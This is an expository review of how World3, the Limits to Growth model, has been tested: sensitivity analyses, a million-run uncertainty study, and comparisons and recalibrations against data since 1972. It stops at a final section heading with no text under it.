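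The simplest kind of sensitivity analysis is to change one number, run the model, and put the number back before changing the next. This misses numbers that matter only in combination, so modelers also change several at once. But they cannot try every combination. If each of World3's 400 or so numbers could take just a low value and a high one, the count of combinations would have 121 digits. A Monte Carlo analysis tries a random sample of the combinations. The modeler gives each number a range of likely values, draws one value from every range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

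According to Heath and colleagues, the Meadows team changed its numbers by hand and looked at how the curves moved. Others soon did the same more systematically.

### Three changes of ten percent

In *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976) prevented World3's population collapse by changing three constants by 10 percent each, starting in 1975. The three were the capital needed for a dollar of yearly industrial output, the average lifetime of industrial capital, and the share of industrial output that people consume. All three have units and published statistics, so none is a soft variable, although the Sussex group thought that the World3 team had used poor statistics.

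The simplified calculation of how fast industrial capital grows shows why such small changes matter.

| Change | Yearly growth of industrial capital |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2% |
| Capital per dollar of output rises from $3 to $3.30 | 4.1% |
| Share consumed rises from 43% to 47.3% | 3.8% |
| Lifetime of capital falls from 14 to 12.6 years | 4.4% |
| All three | 2.0% |

Investment adds 12.3 percent to the capital stock each year and wear removes 7.1 percent, so capital grows at 5.2 percent. A modest change in either rate makes a large change in the growth rate. Over 75 years, unchecked growth at 5.2 percent would multiply capital more than fortyfold, compared with about fourfold at 2 percent. Vermeulen and De Jongh also ran the opposite changes, which raise the growth rate to 8.8 percent, so the run that escaped collapse was presumably the one with slower growth.

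They thought the result cast doubt on World3's relevance. A year later, M. E. Austin and T. R. Cottler argued that when small changes in a model's inputs alter its output so much, the output is of "little practical interest". Heath and colleagues list their study among the tests of World3, but its title refers to the Forrester world model. The title of Cottler's earlier dissertation, *System analysis techniques applied to the Forrester World Model* (1974), does too, so Austin and Cottler may well have tested World2. Castro and Turner took up the question of sensitivity again in 2012 and 2013.

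Vermeulen and De Jongh changed the three constants starting in 1975, which matters in judging their result. If the Meadows team had measured the constants wrongly, the errors would have applied from 1900 onward. Industrial capital would then have grown 2 percent a year, or fourfold between 1900 and 1970, instead of about 35-fold, and the team would have noticed that its model did not resemble the twentieth century. A change that starts in 1975 does not alter the model's earlier history. It represents a world in which people begin to consume more and invest less, and machines become less productive and wear out sooner.

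*The Limits to Growth* had recommended that industrial capital stop growing, and the three small changes partly do this by cutting its growth rate by more than 60 percent. On this reading, the critics had confirmed the book's message that slower industrial growth can prevent a collapse, at least until the run ends in 2100.

The result is still a problem for anyone who expects a collapse by a certain date. Even without a change in government policy, economies drift enough for consumption to rise by four percentage points or for machines to wear out a year and a half sooner. The standard run therefore describes a world whose investment habits stay within a few percent of their 1970 values for more than a century.

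Jochaud du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021), in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, think that the early studies, and this one in particular, drew some incorrect conclusions because they treated the model's inputs in a very generic way. Ten percent is a crude standard to apply to every constant. A 10% error is small for the capital needed per dollar of output, which Kuznets had found to vary from 2 to 8 between countries, but very large for the world's population in 1970.

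### Which numbers matter most

Vermeulen and De Jongh also ranked World3's constants by changing each one slightly and recording how far the main variables moved. Mathilde Jochaud du Plessix repeated this with modern methods at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Her slides, *Validity and robustness of system dynamics global models* (du Plessix, 2021), list many of the same constants.

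| Sector | Vermeulen and De Jongh | du Plessix |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Capital per dollar of output; lifetime of capital; share consumed | The same three |
| Population | Base life expectancy; length of reproductive life; desired family size | Life expectancy; desired family size |
| Agriculture | Share of land harvested; a factor scaling yields; natural land fertility | Share of land harvested |
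| Pollution | None named | Delay before pollutants take effect |

The first of her two methods, named after the statistician Max Morris, starts from a random set of values and changes one number after another, recording how far the output moves each time. It then repeats this from other random sets. With 100 numbers and 50 starting points, this takes 50 × 101 = 5,050 runs. A number is influential if changing it moves the output a lot on average. If the output moves much more from some starting points than from others, the number's effect is either nonlinear or dependent on other numbers, but the results don't show which.

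The second method, named after Ilya Sobol, can detect interactions but needs many more runs. It divides the variance of the output (the square of its standard deviation) into parts. Suppose the variance of population across all runs is 100, and fixing desired family size would reduce it to 70 on average. Desired family size then accounts for 30 percent of the variance by itself. Now suppose fixing everything except desired family size would leave a variance of 45. Its total contribution is then 45 percent, and the extra 15 points come from its combinations with other numbers.

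Desired family size is the only soft variable in either list. Neither list includes crowding or the curve relating pollution to lifespan. These omissions are some evidence that the most notorious guesses have little effect on the outcome, but the evidence is limited because every entry in Vermeulen and De Jongh's list is a single constant, and a ranking of constants cannot show that the curves matter little.

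Better evidence comes from *Guidelines and Tools for Understanding Dynamic Models* (1976) by Wil Thissen, one of a group of control engineers in Eindhoven who studied how the world models worked. Thissen raised the capital needed per dollar of output from 3 to 4, which noticeably changed the behavior of the whole model. He then raised the 1970 half-life of pollution by the same proportion, from 1.5 to 2 years, which barely affected the other sectors. Multiplying the 1970 level of pollution by ten made only minor differences for about ten years, but doubling the 1970 level of industrial capital considerably altered the later paths of both capital and pollution.

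Thissen called capital and resources the "central power station" of the model. The other sectors mostly depend on these two, which agrees with trials Cole and Curnow had run at Sussex. World2 works in much the same way. When Thissen held its pollution constant from 1970, the other stocks were hardly affected, but when he held its capital constant, population and pollution also stopped changing within a few years.

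Du Plessix reached a similar conclusion by calculating how strongly each feedback loop drives World3 at each moment. In the capital and resource sectors, growth comes from the loop in which capital produces output and output is reinvested in more capital. Decline comes from the shortage of resources, which leaves less to invest. She concluded that the modelers had explained their model correctly.

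All this applies to the standard run, where resources run short before pollution becomes severe. Thissen plotted pollution in that run on a scale that ends at 20 times the 1970 level, where the lifespan multiplier is still 0.97, so the run hardly uses the steep part of the curve. The steep part does matter in the run with twice the resources, where pollution causes the collapse. Thissen (1978), in *Investigations into the World3 Model*, also found that because pollution harms food production, World3 can sustain a much smaller population than the team's separate limits for land and yields would suggest. A guess that makes no difference to the standard run may therefore matter a great deal to the team's claim that larger resources would not help.

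### A million runs

Until 2019 nobody had published a full uncertainty analysis of World3, as far as Heath and colleagues could find. They ran the model a million times, drawing every uncertain number at random each time. Where the 1974 report contained enough data, they calculated a standard deviation from it. Elsewhere they assigned one according to the evidence:

- **Intuition or a single source:** 15 to 20 percent of the number's value.
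- **Two or three sources:** 10 to 15 percent.
- **More sources:** 5 to 10 percent.

They also narrowed the margins for numbers based on many observations, because an average becomes more reliable as the number of observations grows.

The results varied widely. Heath and colleagues divided each output's standard deviation by the variable's value in 1970, which gives the middle column below.

| Variable | Largest normalized standard deviation | In ordinary units |
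|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.43 | About 1.5 billion people; the standard run peaks at about 7 billion |
| Industrial output per person | 0.54 | About $110; the standard run has $300 in 2000 |
| Resources remaining | 0.20 | 18 percentage points of the original stock |
| Pollution | 3.6 | 3.6 times the 1970 level |

The pollution figure looks far worse than the others partly because it is measured against the 1970 level. Pollution in the model grows to many times that level, so even a moderate error in a later year looks large. If pollution stood at 12 times its 1970 level, for example, a standard deviation of 3.6 times that level would be 30 percent of pollution's value in that year, which is less than the 37 percent for industrial output in 2000.

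By 2030, the populations in half of the runs fell within a range of 1.5 billion, and those in 90 percent fell within a range of 3.76 billion. The average run stayed well below the standard run, so the published line was not in the middle of the range its uncertain inputs allowed. Yet most runs rose and fell in much the same way, and Heath and colleagues concluded that more than 95 percent had "nearly identically shaped trend lines". They thought that the exact numbers might be of little practical use, as Austin and Cottler had said, but that the model's behavior was still of interest.

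They plotted a hundred of the runs individually. In some of these, population passed ten billion before falling. In one it stayed low throughout, and in two it rose slowly until 2100 without collapsing. If the hundred were a fair sample, the true share of runs like those two could be as high as about 7 percent. Even that share is small, which is real support for the behavior-mode defense.

### Weaknesses of the test

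The figure of 95 percent has less behind it than its precision suggests. Heath and colleagues did not sort the million runs by shape. They drew lines through the percentiles of the results, such as the population that 5 percent of runs exceeded in each year, and saw that these lines all had similar shapes. But a percentile line does not follow any one run. Three invented runs show how it can mislead, with population in billions:

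| | 2000 | 2030 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Run B | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Run C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Highest value | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Middle value | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Lowest value | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The highest, middle and lowest percentile lines all fall after 2030, although population in run C never changes. The hundred individual runs are better evidence for a common shape than these lines are.

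A more serious weakness is that the ranges were narrow. Donella Meadows had described some of the parameters as guesses, perhaps only of the right order of magnitude, so the true value could be three times as large. In the test, the widest standard deviation for a number based on intuition was 20 percent. Doubling such a number would take a draw five standard deviations above its usual value. With a bell-shaped distribution, that happens about three times in ten million draws, so a million runs would probably not include one. Heath and colleagues had chosen their "essentially arbitrary" ranges to avoid changes by orders of magnitude. The test therefore shows that the mode persists under errors of the usual statistical size, but it does not cover the much larger errors that Meadows thought possible.

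The way they varied the curves also limits the test. In each run, they drew one random number for a whole table and used it to move all the points together. Take the curve for pollution and lifespan, and suppose that each of its points had a standard deviation of 15 percent. A draw of 0.2 puts every point at the 20th percentile of its range:

| Pollution (1970 = 1) | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
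| Original multiplier | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| After a draw of 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The whole curve moves down by about 13 percent, but the harm still accelerates at the same level of pollution. No run used a curve that stays flat until pollution reaches 90 and then drops, or one where most of the harm occurs below 20. In 1972, the shape of this curve was at least as uncertain as its height.

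The million runs varied the numbers in different parts of the model independently, which lets errors cancel out. If ten factors are multiplied together and each has an independent error of about 10 percent, the result is typically off by about a third. If the team was pessimistic and set all ten factors 10 percent too high, the result is 2.6 times the correct value. A team that shares a view of the world may well make errors in the same direction, and the runs include almost no such cases.

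Drawing each number independently can also make the results look too uncertain. A long lifetime for capital fits the historical record only if each machine produces less, but the random draws pair long lifetimes with productive machines as often as with unproductive ones. Heath and colleagues knew that some of their runs departed drastically from history, but left them in because there were too few to affect the results.

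Every run used the same equations and assumed no change in policy. Heath and colleagues suggested that a future study could also randomize the date of a major policy change. They warned, too, that combining many things into one variable, as World3 does, might cause larger errors than all the uncertain numbers.

### Why growth ends in decline

The behavior mode is stable mainly because of how World3 treats resources. Thissen showed this with a few lines of algebra in his paper on understanding models. World3 calculates resource use as

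resource use = population × use per person.

It reads the use per person from a table. Up to about 500 dollars of industrial output per person, which covers the whole standard run, the table is close to a straight line through zero:

use per person ≈ *a* × industrial output per person,

where *a* is a constant. Population multiplied by output per person is simply total output, so

resource use ≈ *a* × total industrial output.

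Nothing refills the stock of resources, and it cannot fall below zero. If the model adds up industrial output over all the years it will ever run, the sum can therefore never exceed

initial resources / *a*.

In World3, cumulative industrial output cannot exceed a fixed total. Faster growth reaches that total sooner, which is why many changes that make industry grow faster also bring the decline forward. Slower growth delays this, but no growth rate lets output keep growing, or even stay level, forever.

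Capital begins to shrink well before the resources are gone, because extracting them takes up more and more of it. In the simplified calculation, capital stops growing when investment only just replaces worn-out machines. With the standard constants, this happens when about 33 percent of the resources are left. The figure is 40 percent with Vermeulen and De Jongh's slow-growth constants and about 26 percent with their fast-growth constants. Changing the constants moves the turning point and affects how soon the world reaches it, but cannot remove it. Thissen's algebra also implies that the run in which Vermeulen and De Jongh averted a population collapse would still have ended in industrial decline if they had continued it long enough.

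In World2's base run, too, falling natural resources make capital less effective and lower the standard of living until population declines, according to the course solutions from MIT OpenCourseWare.

This also tests Meadows's statement that the physical limits could be wrong by a factor of ten or more without changing the general conclusions. At 4 percent growth, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 2,500-year supply about 115, so industry would still run out of resources before 2100. At 2 percent growth, the larger supply lasts almost 200 years. She was right that the growth would end, but whether it would end within a hundred years, as *The Limits to Growth* had said, depends on the numbers.

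The answer also depends on what counts as "collapse", because the World3 team never said how large a fall had to be. With a fixed stock of resources, industry must eventually decline, but it could fall by half in twenty years or in two hundred. In the million runs, the death rate was most uncertain around 2040, when the standard run's population begins to fall, and Heath and colleagues noted that the severity of the decline varied strongly from run to run. A critic might count a population that falls gently from seven billion to six as a different outcome from one that falls to three, while a modeler might count both as overshoot and decline. In *Sensitivity Analysis in System Dynamics*, Tank-Nielsen (1976) treated how to judge a model's sensitivity, and who should judge it, as a central question.

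### Robust models and robust conclusions

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz gave an example of how a stable result can mislead. In *Understanding World Models* (Keyfitz, 1977), he discussed a simulation called TEMPO, which its makers had applied to 19 countries. In every one of them, slower population growth led to faster growth in income per person. The makers called this conclusion "extremely robust", because the countries were so different. But two other researchers, Brian Arthur and Geoffrey McNicoll, had traced it to a single equation that all 19 simulations shared. In that equation, income per person depends on capital per worker:

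income per person = technology × (capital / workers)^0.25

If the number of workers rises by 10 percent and capital stays the same, income per person must fall by about 2.4 percent. The result would have been the same in any number of countries, and no one could learn anything about those countries from it.

World3 is more complicated because it has several limits, and the runs with more resources end in a pollution crisis instead. The standard run, however, resembles TEMPO. If a resource stock can only shrink, nearly all of a million runs will show industrial decline. Heath and colleagues themselves wrote that without a separate renewable resource the model was "nearly guaranteed" to produce a collapse. The sensitivity tests trace the outcome to an assumption about resources, which answers the critics who said it was an accident of made-up numbers. But the evidence for that assumption has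 to come from outside the model. The Sussex group had attacked the same assumption when it added continuous technical progress.

A model with renewable resources can behave differently. Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, describe a small model with a population, a stock of goods, a resource that regrows and another that does not. The nonrenewable resource always runs out if the population survives. But the population can then live on the renewable one, provided that

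*B* < *h* < *B* + *C*,

where *h* is the rate at which people can harvest, *B* is what each person uses when the population is steady, and *C* measures how much nature can regrow. With *B* at 0.4 and *C* at 1, a steady population requires a harvest rate between 0.4 and 1.4. At 0.3 people cannot feed themselves, and at 1.5 they harvest faster than nature can recover.

Rough numbers are not enough in such a model, because raising *h* from 1.3 to 1.5 removes the possibility of a lasting population. The behavior-mode defense worked for World3's standard run because the model's resource sector allows only one long-run outcome. A decline is still possible with renewable resources. Heath and colleagues cite an energy study in which total production fell sharply after 2060 despite strong growth in renewables. Badoual and colleagues found that the population always collapsed when damage to nature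 was permanent, but not always when the damage could heal.

### What policy advice requires

Brian Hayes accepted that exponential growth must end, but in *American Scientist* he objected to how the modelers used their results. They said their graphs showed only dynamic tendencies, but they also made blunt statements about the next hundred years and offered the models as a guide to public policy. Forrester, for example, told a congressional committee in the 1970s that reducing investment in industry and food production would slow population growth. Hayes thought such a painful proposal needed very rigorous support. He called the model behind *The Limits to Growth* "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

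Keyfitz had already rejected one possible defense of the models, that a policymaker needs only the difference between a run with a policy and a run without it, and that errors common to both runs might cancel. He pointed out that nothing in mathematics makes a difference less variable than the quantities it comes from.

The resource calculation supports this. A government might want to know how much time it would gain by cutting growth from 4 percent to 2 percent.

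| Supply at 1970 rates of use | Lasts at 4% growth | Lasts at 2% growth | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 years | 60 years | 90 years | 30 years |
| 2,500 years | 115 years | 197 years | 81 years |

When the supply is ten times as large, exhaustion at 4 percent growth is almost twice as far away, but slowing growth gains 2.7 times as much time. The behavior mode is the same in every case, so a government weighing the cost of slower growth against the time gained would learn little from the mode alone.

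People who accept the same model can also give different policy advice. Thissen found that a policy "much simpler and less far-reaching" than the Meadows team's was enough to make World3 considerably more stable. His earlier work had already suggested that two changes could provide most of the stabilization. One would stabilize capital and resources, perhaps by spending part of industrial output on conserving resources, and the other would reduce the number of children per family. Thissen and the Meadows team agreed about why the standard run collapses but disagreed about how much of society had to change to prevent it.

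A similar result holds for Earth for All, a more complicated successor to World3 that Jørgen Randers of the original team helped to start. Its most hopeful scenario relies on 21 policies. *A sensitivity analysis of the Earth for all model* (2024) found that six of them produced nearly the same results as all 21 on six measures of human well-being.

System dynamics has its own standards for deciding when a model is good enough to use. Hayes quotes a paper in which Forrester and his student Peter Senge described the final aim of testing as "transferred confidence in a model's usefulness as a basis for policy change". They meant the confidence of the people who would have to act, and Hayes judged that World3 had never gained it. According to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Forrester and Senge proposed 17 tests, covering a model's structure, its behavior and its policy implications.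 John Sterman wrote in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (1983) that no responsible modeler would be satisfied with only one test, and he later reorganized the 17 into 12.

The studies of World3's numbers mostly tested its behavior. Structural tests check other things, such as whether an equation still makes sense under extreme conditions. World3's treatment of food only partly passes this test. When there is no food, the food multiplier falls to zero, but people in the model die no faster than they would with a life expectancy of 20 years. The resource sector does worse, because manufacturers in the standard run do not use resources more sparingly even when extraction uses 90 percent of industrial capital. Heath and colleagues kept the equation for resource use in all of their million runs, so the runs could not show how much this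 flaw matters.

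## Comparisons of World3 with data since 1972

Running World3 with different numbers shows how much the guesses matter, but not whether they were right. To judge that, researchers use the more than fifty years of data recorded since 1972. Some compare old scenarios with the new data without changing the model. Others recalibrate the model, adjusting its constants until its output fits the new data as closely as possible.

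Comparing an old scenario with new data is a harder test than recalibrating the model, because the modelers produced the scenario before the data existed. Recalibration fits the model to the data, so the constants required for the fit and the model's projections beyond the period of the data matter more than the fit itself.

### Old scenarios beside new data

*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared figures for 1970 to 2000 with three of the Meadows team's scenarios: the standard run, comprehensive technology and the stabilized world. Comprehensive technology assumes almost unlimited resources, extensive recycling, strict pollution control, doubled farm yields and birth control for everyone. The stabilized world adds two-child families and a deliberate limit on industrial growth. Turner left out the years before 1970 because the team had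 used them to calibrate the model.

The standard run came closest to the data. Its values for 2000 were within about 5 percent of the data for food per person, and within about 15 percent for industrial output per person and pollution. The technology scenario's figure for services was far too high, and the stabilized world scenario's population was about a quarter too low.

This is a success for a model from the early 1970s, but the other two scenarios were easy to outperform because both assume that the world began a huge program of reform in the 1970s, which it did not. Turner did not test the run with twice the resources, and he could hardly have told it apart from the standard run. In the standard run, a little over 70 percent of the resources remained in 2000, so extraction costs had not begun to rise. Until they do, doubling the stock changes only the amount left in the ground. The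 comparison therefore could not show whether the world was heading for a resource crisis or a pollution crisis.

The match for population was partly luck. Birth and death rates were both too high in the standard run, and the two errors cancelled.

In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), Turner extended most of the data to 2010 and again found that the standard run matched the data most closely. In that run, industrial output per person starts to fall steeply around 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and population shrinks by roughly half a billion per decade from about 2030. Turner concluded that the world appeared to be "on the cusp of collapse", although he called the agreement with the data "not a complete validation".

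In *Update to Limits to Growth*, a Harvard thesis that Turner supervised, Branderhorst (2020) repeated the comparison with the data available in 2019. Branderhorst, who has since published as Gaya Herrington, used the 2004 version of the model and added the scenario with double resources, often called BAU2. For each of ten variables, she identified the scenario closest to the data. A scenario counted only if, for at least one data series, it was also within 20 percent on level and average error and within 50 percent on recent rate of change. When scenarios tied, she counted them all.

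| Times closest to the data | Standard run | Double resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 model, Branderhorst | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 1972 model, Branderhorst | 3 | – | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1972 model, Turner in 2014 | 6 | – | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Even in the old version of the model, the standard run no longer fit the data best, but the margins were small. For population, the standard run differed from the data by 6 percent, compared with 5 percent for the two scenarios ahead of it. For human welfare, the technology scenario ranked first because its rate of change was off by 42 percent, within the 50 percent limit, while the double-resource scenario's was off by 66 percent. Branderhorst warned that one more year of data could reverse such results. Several of the scenarios' curves separate clearly only after 2020, and most of her data series ended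 between 2016 and 2018.

The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) describes the close fit of all four scenarios as "a testament to the accuracy of World3". The scenarios end in a resource collapse, a pollution collapse, a moderate decline and a stable world, so data that fit all four cannot distinguish between them. The article acknowledges this for the two scenarios that fit best. Both show growth stopping within a few decades, but a sharp decline follows in one and a moderate decline in the other.

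### Proxies for what nobody measures

Many of World3's variables have no counterpart in published data, so every comparison needs proxies. The two main recalibrations, *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) and a 2026 one by Costa-Alves and colleagues, also need them.

| World3 variable | Turner | Branderhorst | Nebel and colleagues | Costa-Alves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
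| Pollution | Carbon dioxide above its 1900 level | The same; plastic | Carbon dioxide | An index based on carbon dioxide |
| Resources | Fossil fuels left | Fossil fuels left; 21 metals left | Fossil fuel use | Not fitted |
| Services | Electricity use; literacy | Education index; health and education spending | Education index | Service capital |
| Industrial output | Index of industrial production | The same; fixed investment | Index of industrial production | Economic output per worker |

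The result of a comparison can depend on which proxy is used. In Branderhorst's comparison, pollution in the standard run was 59 percent too high when measured against carbon dioxide and 20 percent too low when measured against plastic. Neither proxy measures the lead and pesticides that World3's pollution variable covers. Costa-Alves and colleagues call the use of greenhouse gas data for this variable a known mismatch.

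Even a single proxy can be read in very different ways. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose from about 326 parts per million in 1970 to 369 in 2000, an increase of 13 percent. Turner subtracted 300, roughly the level in 1900, because World3 starts with no pollution. The remainder rose from 26 to 69, or about 2.7 times, close to the standard run's threefold rise. Subtracting the 1900 level is reasonable, but without that step the 13 percent increase would have contradicted the model.

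For resources, Turner had to estimate how much fossil fuel the earth originally held. About 76 percent of it remained in the ground in 2000 by his low estimate, and 91 percent by his high estimate. The range included or came close to the values in every scenario, so this variable could not provide evidence against any of them.

An education index is a poor proxy for services in World3. The index rises with years of schooling and has a ceiling, so its growth must slow as countries approach the top, whereas World3 measures services in dollars per person, which have no ceiling. In the model, services lengthen life mainly through health care, which the index does not measure.

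### Fitting 35 constants to eight series

Nebel and colleagues let a computer search for better values of 35 constants in the 2004 model. They measured the mismatch with each data series as

error = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data.

If the model gives 10, 12 and 14 and the data are 10, 11 and 12, the differences are 0, 1 and 2. The average of their squares is 1.67, the square root of that is 1.29, and dividing by the data's average of 11 gives an error of 0.12. The researchers multiplied each series' error by a weight based on how much they trusted its data, from 1 for population down to 0.5 for the least reliable series, and averaged the results.

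The program first tried values for each constant between half and one and a half times its default. It kept the best set and repeated the search from there. The total error fell 18 percent, from 0.332 for the standard run to 0.272, but some series fitted worse.

| Series | Compared by | Standard run | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Level | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Human welfare | Level | 0.089 | 0.178 |
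| Ecological footprint | Level | 0.462 | 0.343 |
| Industrial output | Growth rate | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | Growth rate | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | Growth rate | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Resources | Growth rate | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | Growth rate | 0.929 | 0.619 |

The error for human welfare doubled, and the errors for food and resources rose. With the stated weights, the reductions in error for industrial output, pollution and services together exceed the net improvement. The researchers used proxies for these three variables and compared all three by growth rate.

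The total averages the errors for levels and growth rates, although the two kinds of error mean different things. For food, an error of 1.1 means that the model's yearly growth was typically wrong by more than the average growth rate, not that the amount of food was wrong by 110 percent.

Nebel and colleagues used growth rates because the model and the data often had different units. This avoids converting the units, but it leaves the levels of those series untested, and World3's tables depend on levels. Health spending of 20 dollars per person can grow at the same rate as spending of 40 dollars, yet the life expectancy multiplier is 1.4 at the lower level and 1.6 at the higher. The problem is more serious for resources, because the size of the remaining supply determines when the collapse occurs and growth in use reveals almost nothing about that size. Fossil fuel use can grow by 2 percent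 a year whether the supply would last 250 years or 2,500 at today's rate of use.

### Constants that the data cannot pin down

Some of the recalibrated constants are hard to believe:

| Constant | Default | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Share of working-age people in the labor force | 75% | 102% |
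| Time needed to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | About 6 months |
| Initial resources | 1.0 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |

The lifetime of industrial capital shows the largest relative change, but its listed default is odd because it differs from the 14 years the Meadows team used. A lifetime of 15.2 years is only 9 percent above the team's figure.

Fitting the data required a constant that puts 102 percent of working-age people in the labor force, which is impossible, so the constant is probably compensating for an error elsewhere in the model. The pollution delay of 116 years may be doing the same. It slows the growth of modeled pollution to fit the total concentration of carbon dioxide, which has grown slowly, and it moves the pollution peak about fifty years later. Nebel and colleagues themselves question the use of carbon dioxide as a proxy for pollution.

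The researchers also repeated the search from different starting points. Starting from the standard run's resource stock, it ended with a slightly smaller one. When it started from twice that stock, it ended between the two starting values, with a slightly lower total error. The data therefore do not determine the size of the stock. If a resource would last 250 years at constant use but consumption grows 4 percent a year, adding 30 percent to the stock postpones exhaustion by about six years, as long as the whole period from 2024 to 2030 in which the researchers expected the collapse.

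Costa-Alves and colleagues fitted all of the model's sectors except resources at once, using 22 data series for 1960 to 2020. They list 54 constants in their results but 55 in their conference abstract. They rewrote World3 so that a computer could calculate how a small change in each constant affects the total error, which makes the search much faster than trying values one by one. Starting from the standard constants, the search reached an error of 0.826. Searches from fifteen other starting points lowered the error only to 0.803, and the researchers concluded that several separate sets of constants each fit about as well as any set close to them.

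Fourteen of the 22 series described population, and each series had equal weight, so the fit was mostly to population data. The model matched total population and life expectancy to within 5 or 6 percent. It could not match the growth of output since 2000, because each unit of capital in World3 yields the same output however much technology improves. In 1973, the Sussex group had already criticized the model for leaving out technical progress. The paper contradicts itself on farmland, stating that the model cannot reproduce the recent levelling off but later listing this among the good fits.

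The researchers left resources out of the fit because the world's proved reserves grew over the period, as companies found more than they extracted, while World3's resource stock can only shrink. They instead set the initial stock from the latest reserve figures.

Costa-Alves and colleagues set out to learn which constants the data could determine, but they name only one item that it could not, the effect of pollution on mortality. Pollution had never been high enough for the effect to show. World3 represents this effect with the curve whose multiplier is 0.75 at 60 times the 1970 pollution level. In their runs up to 2020, pollution stayed below ten times the 1970 level, so nine of the curve's eleven entries, those from 20 upward, made no difference to the results, and the data since 1972 has added nothing to what the Meadows team knew about them.

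Fitting the model's sectors together revealed some links that fitting one sector at a time would miss. For example, the effect of putting more capital into farming on death rates appeared only when the researchers estimated the capital and population constants jointly.

Neither recalibration tried to correct the table functions, which contain the most disputed guesses in World3. Nebel and colleagues report changes only to constants. Costa-Alves and colleagues kept the points in the model's 53 tables but joined them with smooth curves instead of straight lines, because their method needs slopes that do not jump. They decided not to fit the points because there were too few reliable data to estimate so many numbers.

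### What a good fit shows

World3 is supposed to describe growth followed by decline, but the data so far cover only growth, and much simpler formulas match that. An exponential curve and a straight line, each drawn through the United Nations population figures for 1970 and 2020, give the following (in billions):

| | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 3.70 | 4.44 | 5.32 | 6.15 | 6.99 | 7.84 |
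| Exponential, 1.5% a year | 3.70 | 4.30 | 5.00 | 5.81 | 6.75 | 7.84 |
| Straight line | 3.70 | 4.53 | 5.36 | 6.18 | 7.01 | 7.84 |

The same error formula gives 0.04 for the exponential, 0.018 for the recalibrated World3 and 0.007 for the straight line, which fits best. A close fit up to 2020 is compatible with three very different outcomes. By 2100, the exponential would reach 26 billion people and the straight line about 14.5 billion, while World3's standard run would be deep in decline.

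Turner replied that World3 has to match many variables that affect one another, so a serious flaw in one part should cause visible errors in others. This makes its success more impressive than that of a line fitted to a single series. But in his own comparison, population matched the data even though birth and death rates were both wrong. The argument also applies only to the parts of the model that have been active. At the pollution level of 2000, World3's pollution curve reduced life expectancy by about 0.2 percent, so an error in the steep part of the curve could not have spread to other variables.

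A recalibration published in 2015 shows that the limits have had little effect so far. The researchers fitted World3 to data for 1995 to 2012 twice, once as usual and once with pollution and resource depletion switched off. The estimated capital needed per dollar of industrial output was 3.64 dollars both times. Branderhorst notes that the researchers did not run their version into the future to see whether it collapsed.

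Turner tried to check one of the curves behind the decline. He started from the ratio of the energy oil companies obtain to the energy they use to extract it. Estimates of this ratio ranged from 10 to 20, so extraction used 5 to 10 percent of the energy produced. He assumed that extraction took a similar share of capital and that the world had used about half of its conventional oil. His estimate roughly agrees with World3's table, which gives 10 percent when half the resources remain.

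This is better evidence than a match between outputs because it tests an assumption directly. But it covers only the start of the curve's rise, and nobody has observed the steep part. Conventional oil is also only part of the stock. Even by Turner's low estimate of all energy resources, three-quarters were still in the ground in 2000.

Turner also ran the model with a different extraction curve, in which new technology keeps costs near their current level until resources are close to exhaustion. The collapse came one to two decades later and was steeper. The two curves fit the past equally well because they separate only at levels of depletion the world has not reached.

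The recalibrations were even less likely to find a future without collapse. Nebel and colleagues report that the main variables overshot and collapsed in all their variations, and they treat this as a sign of robustness. But they kept World3's equations, and Costa-Alves and colleagues trace overshoot and collapse to the model's feedback structure, not to the tuning of its constants. Finding a decline again is therefore no new evidence that one will happen, as with the million runs by Heath and colleagues.

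### Castro and Turner on imminent collapse

In 2012 Rodrigo Castro of the University of Buenos Aires argued in the journal *GAIA* that it was premature to announce an imminent collapse based on simulation models. According to Turner, the dispute centered on an earlier finding by Vermeulen and De Jongh that changing three constants by 10 percent prevented World3's population collapse.

In a 2013 reply, Turner repeated the experiment and found that the changes only delayed the collapse. Industrial output per person stayed level for decades before it fell, so in his view the critics had unknowingly recreated part of the "stabilized world" scenario. He also argued that an oversensitive model could not have matched forty years of independent data.

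The data rule out a drift of that size before 2010. By the earlier simplified calculation, industrial capital would only have doubled after 1975 with such a drift, instead of growing about sixfold, and researchers would have noticed. But the constants could still drift after 2010, and a good match with the past does not make the model less sensitive to future changes.

Turner's experiment also supports part of Castro's case, because if such modest changes can postpone collapse for decades, it is hard to call it imminent. Turner was defending the behavior mode, although the title of his 2014 paper asks about the date of collapse.

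Castro and Jacovkis (2015), in *Global Models and Applied Mathematics*, consider the objections to the Meadows model "in general very sound", but they think refusing to use world models would be a mistake. Because social behavior is hard to predict, they want modelers either to include a strong random element or to compare very different scenarios based on a wide range of assumptions. They point out that two writers foresaw the fall of the Soviet Union without using any mathematics.

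### The predicted peaks and the latest data

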